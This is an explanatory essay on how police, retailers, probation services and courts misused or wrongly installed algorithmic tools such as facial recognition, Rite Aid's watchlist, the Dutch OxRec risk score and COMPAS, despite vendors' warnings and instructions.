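The complaint quotes a US forensic standards body, OSAC, which advises that current systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and that the lower figure suits only ideal conditions. Pinellas could have included a figure like this in its training. Software can also measure the distance between the eyes and reject a picture that falls short, which would have stopped a bad search whether or not the sergeant remembered his training. In WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026), Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer who represents Dillon, complained about the lack of technical safeguards against poor photographs. With such a check, police would lose some leads, since a lot of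 security footage would fail it.

### "A people problem"

The Pinellas sheriff's office rejected the lawsuit's account of its role. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the office called the case "a people problem" rather than a failure of the software or its own failure. The office said that face recognition results are never matches, that the officer was wrong to find probable cause based on such a result, and that liability for doing so "rests solely" with the officer. It also said its agreement with Jacksonville Beach required the city to send officers for training before they used the system, and it told WUSF that the claim it had failed to train officers was "patently false".

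Much of this is fair. The caution did reach the Jacksonville Beach police, who repeated it in their general order. No manual could have forced the investigator to tell the judge about the licence plates. If Dillon's lawyers are right about what the investigator left out, he withheld evidence that would have mattered even if the police had used no software.

But the investigator got the result by email from a sergeant in another agency. A rule that officers must take a course before they log in does not cover someone who only reads the emailed result, even though that person decides whether to seek a warrant. Jacksonville Beach may have trained this investigator anyway, but Dillon's lawyers believe it did not do so adequately.

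The same handover had gone wrong in Jacksonville before. In 2015, detectives there ran a poor photograph through FACES while looking for a man who had sold $50 worth of crack cocaine. According to the complaint, the software gave Willie Allen Lynch a low score, but an analyst sent the officers his photograph and criminal history and presented him as the likely culprit. She later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. The detectives conceded they had never received the pictures of the other candidates. Lynch has always maintained the match was false.

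Other disputes involve people even further from the vendor. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched his face. The casino was the deployer, and whatever its vendor had written about checking results, the arresting officer worked for an organisation that had never bought the software. If these cases are typical, a warning is most likely to get lost when a result passes from one organisation to another, and a vendor that trains only its own users will not reach the people who act on the result.

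Dillon's lawyers filed the amended complaint in July 2026. It names the city, the investigator, the sergeant and the sheriff of Jacksonville as defendants. The case had not gone to trial at that point, so the allegations were untested.

### When the warning is printed on the result

Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, puts a caution on the result itself. In a Cleveland murder case, police sent footage of a suspect to a regional intelligence centre and "received an identification" of Qeyeon Tolbert. They used it to get a warrant to search his home, where officers say they found a gun. Gizmodo's *Police use of facial recognition backfires in murder case* reports that the identification came from a Clearview report with a disclaimer at the bottom telling readers to treat the results as investigative leads.

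The judge who issued the warrant did not see the disclaimer, because the police didn't mention that the identification came from face recognition. The defence argued that this omission misled the judge, and the trial court excluded the evidence. The Ohio Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *State v. Tolbert* in September 2025. Under *Franks v. Delaware*, the US Supreme Court case that governs such disputes, courts consider whether an officer misled the judge deliberately or recklessly, and whether the rest of the application would have justified the warrant anyway. According to *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant*, the appeals court did not find that the detective had intentionally made false statements or omissions, and it thought there was enough evidence without the match.

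By April 2026 the state had brought a second appeal in the case, and the ACLU and other groups had filed a brief in it (*Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). The vendor's terms play a limited part in this kind of dispute. The defence cites Clearview's disclaimer as evidence that the police knew, or should have known, how weak the identification was. Nobody has to decide whether ignoring the disclaimer is itself unlawful, and under the appeals court's reasoning an officer can leave the disclaimer out without losing the evidence.

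A federal judge in Kentucky took a firmer line in November 2026, though he relied on the Constitution rather than any vendor's terms. Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective in Florence who had him arrested for cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. The judge ruled that police may not arrest someone "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He refused to dismiss the suit or give the detective immunity at this stage.

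According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police also had a policy of treating face recognition only as a source of leads, so the detective may have broken both his department's rule and the law. That risk gives an officer a much stronger reason to corroborate a match than a disclaimer does. But the ruling does not settle what counts as corroboration, and a detective who had added a photo line-up might have a better defence.

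### Sixteen arrests and an unknown number of searches

Osorio's case probably brings the number of publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States to at least 16. The ACLU had counted 15 as of June 2026, and the list of states that WUSF published with that count did not include Kentucky. Some of the 15 cases are now in court. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. She sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million in September 2026 (Agraz, 2026, *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match Sues*).

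Dillon, Richardson and Lipps were all hundreds of miles from the crime, and Randal Quran Reid, whom police arrested in Georgia on a warrant from Louisiana, had never been to Louisiana. One reason the known cases involve such distant suspects is that large databases contain lookalikes from far away. Another is that these people can prove their innocence, so their arrests are recognized as wrongful. A man who lives two streets from the shop, was at home alone that evening and resembles the thief has no timesheet or plane ticket to show a prosecutor. He may plead guilty or lose at trial, and his arrest will then not be counted as wrongful. The known cases may therefore be the ones that were easiest to expose, and simple checks of a suspect's whereabouts might prevent a smaller share of wrongful arrests than those cases suggest.

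Florida has far fewer known wrongful arrests than facial recognition searches. Three such arrests are known between August 2024 and March 2026: Dillon's, Richardson's and that of Beau Burgess in Orlando. According to the original complaint in Dillon's case, FACES handles more than 8,000 searches a month. At that rate, it would have handled about 160,000 over the same 20 months, and the three arrests may not all have come from FACES.

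Three cases in 160,000 searches don't show that police almost always follow the instructions, because most searches probably never lead to an arrest and the three cases exclude correct arrests based on a match alone. The Post found that 15 of 23 departments had made arrests without independent evidence. This suggests that police skip the step of gathering such evidence far more often than the lawsuits reveal, but it doesn't establish in what share of cases.

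An agency could check how often officers make arrests without independent evidence by reading the files of 300 randomly chosen arrests that followed a face search. If all 300 files contained such evidence, the agency could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of these arrests lacked it. Pinellas is well placed to ask its partners for the files, but Dillon's lawyers believe it does not audit how its partners use the system.

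## Official investigations: Rite Aid and the Dutch probation service

A deployer that doesn't audit its own use of a tool may still have to open its records to a government investigator. A customer thrown out of a shop after a false match, or a defendant who sees only a percentage in a probation report, can't check whether anyone followed the instructions, because the evidence is in alert logs, training slides, messages to the vendor and program code.

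In 2020 a Dutch professor, Gijs van Dijck, criticised OxRec, a score that the Dutch probation service used to predict reoffending. He argued that one of its inputs, a rating of the person's neighbourhood, could lead to ethnic profiling. He could make this criticism from outside the service because the developers had published the formula. But the probation service had programmed the formula into its own software, and outsiders could not see that the software applied it incorrectly. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) discovered this when it read the code in 2025, and published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* in February 2026.

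Investigators tend to choose organisations where they expect problems, so their findings are weak evidence of how common such problems are elsewhere. The inspectorate, for example, chose the probation service after a preliminary study had pointed to risks. Within one organisation, though, an investigator can examine all the alerts or calculations, including the many that never led to a complaint.

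### A watchlist of bad photographs

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of its shops from at least 2012 until 2020 to keep out people it suspected of shoplifting and other crimes. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) quotes Rite Aid's own presentations, logs and correspondence with its vendors. Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations about face recognition but agreed to settle, so they were never tested at trial.

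Staff "enrolled" a suspect by adding a photograph to a watchlist, with a name if they had one. Software then compared camera images of every customer with the list. If a similarity score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen in consultation with its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones with the two pictures and an instruction. The most common instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

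Rite Aid's first vendor warned that photo quality was extremely important: "Without good quality photos, an enrollment is not useful." Rite Aid turned this warning into its own rules, which called for even light on the face, both ears equally visible, a neutral expression, and no glasses.

According to the FTC, staff regularly enrolled pictures that broke these rules. Some were blurry or badly lit, some showed people in hats or looking away from the camera, and others were photographs of a driving licence or a video monitor. One employee told the vendor that most of the images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate. The cameras didn't adjust to changes in daylight, and many of the crimes happened at night.

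The image rules were hard to follow in a pharmacy. Shoplifters do not usually take off their glasses and face the camera with a neutral expression, so staff often had to choose between breaking the rules and leaving a suspect off the list. Rite Aid also trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", so an employee who applied the rules strictly might have looked bad at the job.

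One bad photograph can do a lot of damage, because the software compares it with everyone who walks in. In May 2020 staff in the Bronx enrolled an image that had produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of all the alerts in the chain over that period. More than 99% of the image's alerts came from shops in or near Los Angeles, on the other side of the country. Another enrolled image set off over 900 alerts at more than 130 shops in five days.

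### What staff did when an alert arrived

Rite Aid's second system let staff record the outcome of each alert, such as a bad match or a request that the person leave, and company policy required them to do so every time. The FTC alleges that staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. They recorded thousands of false matches in those months, but so many outcomes were missing that Rite Aid could not work out how often its alerts were wrong.

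Rite Aid could have caught some of the worst enrolments anyway. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of the alerts from the Bronx photograph, and they recorded a bad match every time. Reading those few dozen entries would have given a manager good reason to delete the photograph.

Some alerts carried instructions only to observe the person and provide customer service. For these alerts, staff recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. Asking them to leave went against Rite Aid's instructions rather than a vendor's, and gaps in the log make it hard to say how often it happened. An employee who has ejected a customer has more reason to make an entry than one who has only observed a customer. If most of the missing entries were cases of observation, staff usually followed the instructions.

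Rite Aid also instructed staff to call out the name on the enrolment before asking someone to leave, which would have given a wrongly matched customer a chance to object. Staff often couldn't do this because, as of July 2020, most enrolments had no name. They recorded thousands of instances of asking people to leave because of a nameless enrolment.

Employees also had little help in judging whether a match was right. Alerts with low similarity scores were more likely to be false, but the alerts on employees' phones generally didn't show the score. There may be good reason to hide it, since people easily misread scores, as the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's warrant application suggests. But without a score, staff have to compare the faces themselves, and Rite Aid never trained anyone to do that. Its policy called for one or two hours of training, and the material often covered little more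 than how to use the app and add new enrolments. For almost all employees, the company had no record that they had received even this training.

In one shop, the software matched a Black woman with a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". The employees called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the match was wrong. They should not have needed a manual to avoid that mistake, which is hard to explain except as automation bias.

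The vendors provided disclaimers but no help. In its contract, the first vendor disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, and at least some of its alerts carried a notice that the information came "as is" and at the user's risk. The second vendor's alerts included the phrases "PROBABLE match" and "Discretion is advised."

Rite Aid did not ask either vendor how accurate the product was, and it did not measure false matches during its pilot. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

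The FTC accused Rite Aid of an unfair practice, failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers, so it did not need to show that the company had disobeyed a vendor. The vendors' disclaimers did not protect Rite Aid from the lawsuit, and the warning about photographs was useful as evidence of what the company knew, much as Clearview's disclaimer was useful to the defence in the Cleveland murder case.

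The proposed settlement would ban Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years, according to the FTC's summary of the case. Because Rite Aid was in bankruptcy, the deal needed the bankruptcy court's approval. The company would have to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms derived from them. Before using any other automated biometric surveillance, it would need proof that the system was accurate, and it would have to shut the system down if errors put customers at risk. It would also have to train staff and notify people in writing when it enrolled them in such a system. A careful vendor might give much the same advice, but a company that ignored that advice would be accountable only to the vendor.

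### A formula programmed the wrong way round

Rite Aid's employees could see that many alerts were wrong, and some complained. Dutch probation officers had much less chance of noticing a problem.

Three organisations share probation work in the Netherlands. They write reports for prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, which include an estimate of the risk that the person will offend again. Officers had to fill in OxRec, an algorithmic risk assessment tool, for each report. They did so about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid.

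Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners and published it in 2016. The Dutch version uses 13 facts about a person, such as age, sex, income and drug misuse. Each has a weight that raises or lowers a total, and a formula turns the total into a probability of reoffending within one or two years. For reoffending of any kind, a probability below 30% counts as low risk, 30% to 50% as medium, and above 50% as high.

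The Oxford researchers are the vendor in this case, although they published a formula rather than supplying a finished product. The probation service, as the deployer, had its own software for applying it. The formulas, weights and definitions in the researchers' papers were in effect the instructions for use.

The inspectorate found three faults in the software, all dating from the introduction of OxRec in 2018. The software applied the formula for detained people to those who were not detained, and vice versa, so it underestimated the risk posed by detained people and overestimated the risk posed by others. It also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained, but the swapped formulas corrected this error for them by applying the formula for detained people. Finally, in predictions of general reoffending, the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of the published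 0.571.

The wrong drug weight was a small error by comparison. OxRec is a Cox regression, a model in which the weights act as exponents. Under the published weight, drug misuse multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^0.571, or 1.77, but the software multiplied it by e^0.512, or 1.67. A person whose risk should have been 40% would get about 38%. By itself, this error could never shift an estimate by much more than two percentage points.

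### The developers' part

The inspectorate also criticised features of the Dutch version that the probation service did not create alone. Before adopting OxRec, the service asked the developers to test it on Dutch data. They used the records of 15,401 people from 2011 and 2012 and found that the tool greatly overestimated the risk. They therefore scaled down everyone's estimate by the same factor but kept the weights from the Swedish prisoners.

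After recalibration, OxRec's predictions were right on average, but it was still worse in the Netherlands than in Sweden at distinguishing people who reoffend from people who don't. A standard measure of this is the chance that someone who reoffends has a higher score than someone who doesn't, where 50% is no better than guessing. The figure was 75% in Sweden and 68% in the Netherlands.

The original tool had two further inputs, migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch version left out migration background because treating people differently by ethnicity would conflict with the constitution. Instead, the calculation gives every person 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, which is the share of prisoners in the Swedish data who had one. The Dutch test data did not record severe mental illness, so the calculation assumes that nobody has it. An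 officer cannot enter a client's psychosis, and that client's estimate comes out too low.

The inspectorate accepts that such shortcuts are normal when researchers estimate the risk of a whole population, but objects to using them on individuals. The model's weights depend on one another, so removing an input properly means refitting the model. Nobody refitted it, although the service had been collecting suitable data since 2018.

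The Dutch definitions also differ from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 remaining inputs. For example, the original study counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch service also counts volunteering and looking after children. The developers listed these differences in a supplement to their Dutch study and acknowledged that the new definitions might have contributed to the tool's weaker performance.

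| Change to OxRec | Who was involved | Part of the 21% estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas for detained and non-detained people swapped | Probation service | Yes |
| Drug weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 | Probation service | Yes |
| Migration background replaced by an average | Probation service, with a figure from the developers | Yes |
| Severe mental illness left out | Both, through the developers' Dutch study | Yes |
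| Definitions of 11 inputs changed | Probation service, with the developers' knowledge | No |
| All estimates scaled down | Developers | No |

Only the software errors clearly depart from what the developers published. A deployer that uses its vendor's recalibration and figure for a missing input is hardly ignoring instructions, even if the result is poor.

OxRec also shows how the vendor's design can conflict with the law. The Dutch probation service left out migration background to respect the constitution, which made its version less faithful to the original tool. It kept income and the neighbourhood rating, as in the original, but the inspectorate considers this unlawful because both inputs can stand in for ethnicity and the service never met the strict conditions for using them.

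### What the 21% counts

The investigation's best-known finding is that OxRec would have produced a different risk category in about 21% of cases if the service had applied it as intended. The inspectorate based this figure on every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million of them, rather than on real people's files. It calculated the probability of reoffending twice for each combination, once with the correct formulas, weights and inputs and once as the service's software did, and counted how often the two results fell into different categories.

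For general reoffending, the software's category was too low for 14.4% of combinations and too high for 6.7%. For violent reoffending, it was wrong for about 6%, partly because the formulas for detained and non-detained people are more alike, so swapping them has less effect.

These are percentages of combinations, which the simulation weighted equally even though some are far more common than others. For example, a jobless young man with a drug problem counted as much as a wealthy, married, elderly woman who has a drug problem and has spent two years in prison. The share of real people in the wrong category could therefore be well above or below 21%.

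It is even uncertain whether OxRec underestimated risk more often than it overestimated it. In the simulation, the estimated risk of general reoffending was too low for 75% of combinations, but that may reflect how the simulation was built. OxRec sorts the length of detention into four bands, three of which are for six months or more, and the swapped formulas underestimated risk for exactly the people in those three bands. If the simulation included each band equally often, they made up three-quarters of its combinations. The probation service also assesses suspects, and convicted people who are not in prison, and the swap raised the estimates for them. If they are the majority of its clients, OxRec may have overestimated risk more often.

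The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's letter to parliament about the investigation, loosely attributed the 21% to the faults in the software. The simulation also included the two missing inputs, for which the developers were partly responsible, and left out the changed definitions. The figure is therefore a poor measure of the harm done by the service's programming errors alone.

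### Three tools and a missing combination

For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, probation officers use up to three more tools from a North American research group. Static-99R covers facts that don't change, such as earlier convictions. Stable-2007 covers traits that can change, such as impulsive behaviour, and Acute-2007 covers immediate warning signs, such as access to potential victims. Each is a simple points system, and the inspectorate found no errors in how the service had programmed them.

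The problem arose when an officer used more than one tool. Under the instructions, officers should start with the Static-99R category and move it down one level if the Stable-2007 result is low, or up one level if it is high. Acute-2007 can shift the category in a similar way. For example, a man with 5 points on Static-99R falls in the second-highest of its four categories. If he also scores 12 on Stable-2007, which counts as high, his combined category is the highest. The software never calculated the combined category, so officers had to combine the separate results themselves.

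It isn't entirely clear who required the combined score. The inspectorate attributes the rule to the tools' manuals in its findings, but to the probation service's manual in an appendix. The rule may appear in both. If only the service required a combined score, its software departed from the service's own policy, not from the vendor's instructions.

Officers could at least make up for this omission by combining the scores by hand, which takes a few seconds. They take a course of about six months on assessing sexual offences, in which these tools feature heavily. The inspectorate warned that officers might combine the scores wrongly, but reported no cases of this. Still, the manuals total more than 560 pages, and officers used Stable-2007 about 1,100 times a year. A few lines of code would have saved them from having to remember the rule each time.

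### Errors that training could not fix

Rite Aid employees departed from their instructions when they ejected customers they should only have observed, and a supervisor could have spotted and corrected this. A Dutch probation officer could read every instruction, enter every answer correctly and still get the wrong percentage from OxRec, because the service had installed the formula incorrectly years earlier and the software repeated the error for every client.

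The officers couldn't easily see that prisoners as a group were scoring too low, because the software showed them the result but not the weights behind it, and they assessed one person at a time. Officers who disagreed with a score also had reason to doubt themselves, because a training podcast described an officer's own judgement as no more reliable than a coin toss. Officers' final judgements matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, though that doesn't show how often the score changed their minds.

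A simple test of the software would have helped with this kind of error, though more training for front-line staff would not. A programmer could have invented two clients, one in prison and one not, calculated their risks from the published formulas and compared the results with the software's. The inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to detect the faults, and recommended rechecking the calculations after every change. The developers, who were already working with the service on the Dutch version, could also have helped by supplying examples with known answers.

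Rite Aid's shop staff also could not fix some of its problems. An employee could see that an enrolment had no name or that a photograph was blurry, but could not make the alert display a score or the cameras work in the dark.

Nobody knows how common installation errors are, since few deployers have had an outsider read their code. In its first investigation of algorithms, the inspectorate examined the code of four tools and found that one had faulty calculations and the other three lacked the combined score. Four tools are too few to estimate an error rate, and the inspectorate had picked them because it considered them risky. But the faults in OxRec went undetected for seven years, even though it was a short, published formula that the service used tens of thousands of times a year.

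### Pausing OxRec

In July 2025, the inspectorate told the heads of the three probation organisations about its first findings. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the date of the government's letter to parliament. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 times between July and February, including some uses with the corrected formulas.

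Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, defended the delay in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (van Bruggen, 2026). She wrote that a responsible pause was not possible any earlier because the service first had to agree new ways of working. The service had also told the inspectorate that suspending the tool would seriously disrupt its operations. That fits poorly with its official position that OxRec is only a "mirror" for the officer's own judgement, though changing the routine of so many staff is disruptive in any case.

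During the pause, officers rely on a structured questionnaire and on checks by colleagues. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid saw no need to pause the three tools for sexual offences. The government intends to bring OxRec back once the service has made all the improvements, which include checking the whole program and investigating possible discrimination. In March 2026 Van Bruggen expected to update parliament in the autumn. It is unclear whether officers have resumed using OxRec since then.

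The government maintains that nobody can now establish whether the faults changed any advice or sentence, because the advice always rested on a human judgement that nobody can reconstruct. This is probably true of individual cases. But the service could count how many people received the wrong risk category by running the correct formulas on the answers officers have entered since 2018. The existing estimate is based on 2.9 million hypothetical people.

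## Administrative records and court rulings: risk scores in bail, sentencing and housing

The Dutch government maintains that nobody can establish whether OxRec's faults changed a sentence. In a Wisconsin case, the judge himself estimated the effect of a different risk score. Paul Zilly appeared before Judge James Babler in February 2013 for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in the county jail followed by supervision, and the defence had agreed to a plea deal. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, an investigation of risk scores in American courts, Babler looked at Zilly's scores, called them "about as bad as it could be", overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison. At a hearing that November, he cut the term by six months to 18 months, which he said was probably what he would have given without the score.

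The software was COMPAS, which rates people from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The vendor was Northpointe, and the deployer is the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, which adopted COMPAS across the state in 2012 and attaches the results to the presentence report, a confidential background report for the judge. Judges are end users but don't work for the department, so the result passes outside the organisation that chose the tool, as with the emailed face match in Jacksonville.

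### What COMPAS is for

Northpointe published its manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), six months before Babler sentenced Zilly. It describes COMPAS as a tool for decisions about the placement, supervision and case management of offenders. Much of it concerns treatment, such as what to do for someone who scores high on antisocial friends. It also warns that the risk scales identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.

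A COMPAS score is a rank. Someone who scores 4 looks riskier than 30% of a comparison group and less risky than 60% of it. A 10 puts a person in the riskiest tenth, but it does not tell a judge how many people in that tenth will reoffend. ProPublica checked the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and found that only 20% of those predicted to commit violent crimes went on to do so within two years. (Northpointe disputes the analysis.)

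Predicting crime and deciding punishment also require different facts. In the guide's example, a 51-year-old man with five past arrests for violent or weapons offences, the first at 33, scores 3 for violent risk. He would score 8 if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16. The higher score makes sense for a probation officer deciding whom to watch closely, because young people reoffend more. A judge who set the length of a sentence by the score would punish the younger man more for being young, though judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency.

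COMPAS includes a scale for residential instability, and unstable residential ties raise its score for the risk of missing a court date. Northpointe suggests that treatment plans for people who score high on the poverty scale may need to give priority to a stable income and home, but in a bail or sentencing hearing the same facts can count as a reason to lock someone up. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges in using research at sentencing, told ProPublica that "a drunk guy will look high risk because he's homeless", while a man who had molested a child every day for a year could come out as low risk because he had a job. He considers the scores more useful for setting probation conditions than for deciding who goes to prison.

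Northpointe's position on using COMPAS in sentencing shifted. Tim Brennan, one of the tool's two creators, testified in Zilly's appeal that he had not designed it for sentencing and had "wanted to stay away from the courts", though he had gradually softened. By March 2015 he was promoting that use. Brennan and Ilarraza (2015), in the Northpointe white paper *Connecting the Dots*, listed "length of sentence" first among the decisions that risk and needs assessments should inform. They wrote that high-risk offenders should get more incarceration, and that Northpointe had explicitly designed COMPAS to meet the requirements of new state sentencing laws.

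The white paper came too late to influence Babler. It said that professional discretion must prevail, but a judge who read it could reasonably conclude that the vendor approved of longer sentences for people with high scores. Amazon's police customers also received conflicting guidance when the company recommended one threshold in public and others in private.

### What *Loomis* allowed and forbade

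The leading case on COMPAS in sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its risk scales.

Loomis's presentence report carried a warning from the Department of Corrections that risk scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or who goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the trial judge, Scott Horne, that the high scores were factors in determining the appropriate sentence. Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision, and the risk assessment tools. He said that Loomis's history and the tools suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend".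 The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

That warning was the deployer's policy rather than the vendor's instruction. It was specific and appeared in the same report as the score, so it was about as well placed as a written warning can be.

Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence, but it made the department's warning a legal limit and added to it.

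| A judge may use a COMPAS score as one factor in | A judge may not use it |
|---|---|
| Diverting low-risk offenders from prison | To decide whether an offender goes to prison |
| Assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community | As the deciding factor in that assessment |
| Setting the terms of probation and supervision | To decide how severe the sentence is |

The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

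These rules are hard to keep apart. For many defendants the alternative to supervision in the community is prison, so a judge who uses the score to help decide that supervision would be unsafe is also using it to help decide on prison. Diverting a low-risk offender is likewise a decision about whether he goes to prison. Horne cited high scores when he ruled out probation, and the court found no error, which counts against reading the ruling as allowing scores only to keep people out of prison.

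The court's reason was that Horne had given the score "little or no weight", based partly on his statement at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. He may well be right, given Loomis's record and the shooting. But a judge defending his own sentence has a motive to say that a disputed factor made no difference. Babler's estimate of six months is more persuasive because it counted against the sentence he had imposed.

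Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. She wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. An appeal court would probably struggle to tell the two apart from a transcript, because a judge who relied on the score can satisfy the rule by listing other factors. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it. She also complained that the justices had not understood COMPAS and that the lawyers could answer few of their questions about it. The court "needed all the help it could get," she wrote, yet it had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

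### Five more warnings

Any presentence report with COMPAS scores must now list these limits. The court said it should also give judges five cautions:

- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs its factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
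- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

This safeguard relies only on written cautions, which is a strange remedy for a case in which the judge had already received a written warning and cited the score anyway. The cautions are also closer to disclaimers than to instructions. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants still doesn't know how much to discount a particular defendant's score, and can't work it out because the formula is secret.

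The caution about validation leaves the reader to do the deployer's job. Wisconsin had used COMPAS statewide since 2012, and the department could have tested it on the state's own offenders. New York published such a test, of more than 16,000 people on probation, but only 11 years after its first pilot. The court allowed this caution to be removed or revised once Wisconsin had done a study.

It is unclear whether the cautions changed any sentences. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica report on the ruling, suggested that judges might find them hard to follow, but that was a prediction. There seems to be no published comparison of sentences before and after the ruling. Wisconsin would be a good place to make one because the state stopped including scores in presentence reports while it waited for the decision. Researchers could compare a period with scores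 and the department's short warning, one without scores, and one with scores and the court's longer warning. COMPAS typically labels a 7 as medium risk and an 8 as high. If people who scored 8 used to get noticeably longer sentences than similar people who scored 7, and the gap closed after the ruling, the cautions probably helped.

The vendor treated the decision as an endorsement. equivant, the brand that now covers Northpointe's products, subtitled its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", though the document also quotes the condition that judges observe the limits.

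### Bail in Kentucky

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out that the courts in *Loomis* and in *Malenchik v. State*, an earlier Indiana Supreme Court decision, accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges keep discretion over how to use them. A judge who sets a score aside is therefore using a freedom that both rulings depend on. Records of how often judges do this mainly show how much a recommendation influences them.

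Kentucky, which has some of the best records, made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Under the law, defendants rated as low or moderate risk were presumptively to be released before trial without a secured financial bond, but the judge made the final decision. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for these defendants would have risen from 63% to 100% if judges had followed the presumption every time. The actual rate rose to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below 63%.

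The median judge granted release without a financial bond to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and so overruled the presumption in favor of such release about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70% of these defendants, while others almost never did.

All of these departures made the outcome stricter because the figures cover only low- and moderate-risk defendants. The presumption for these defendants was release without a bond, so a judge could depart from it only by being stricter. We would need the equivalent figures for high-risk defendants to know whether Kentucky's judges were also more lenient than the tool.

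The law had more effect at first. The Intercept (2020), citing a 2018 study by Stevenson, reports that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessment became mandatory, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. The overall release rate never rose by close to 13 points, presumably because some people released without bail would otherwise have paid it.

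Albright studied Kentucky's bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, using a change in the recommendations judges received that left the risk predictions the same. The recommendations had their own effect on decisions, so a vendor or legislature that supplies only a score gives up some influence over judges.

Kentucky's legislature, not the tool's vendor, required judges to look at the risk assessment, but judges could still lawfully require bail from a low-risk defendant. Release rates therefore can't be used to tell whether judges complied. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, though, and a presumption that the median judge rejects two-thirds of the time will not do much to achieve that. Unlike a software default, the presumption took little extra effort to reject, because Kentucky's judges had to decide each case anyway.

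### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia adopted a risk assessment tool in all its courts in 2002. The legislature wanted it to identify the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders, so that judges could divert them from the recommended jail or prison term to probation or another lighter alternative. Stevenson and Doleac found that the median judge diverted only about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Among everyone eligible for assessment, the diversion rate was 34% before statewide adoption and 33% after. Some judges may have wanted to divert more people but lacked local alternatives to jail, though diversion rates were also low in many of the most populous counties.

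*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes an analysis which found that Virginia's judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool at first but later relied on it less, a pattern similar to Kentucky's.

According to the state's sentencing commission, judges using the tool sent nearly half of these defendants to alternatives to prison in 2014. Before the tool arrived, judges were already diverting about a third of eligible offenders. A rate of agreement therefore overstates the tool's influence, because it counts judges who would have chosen probation anyway as having followed the recommendation.

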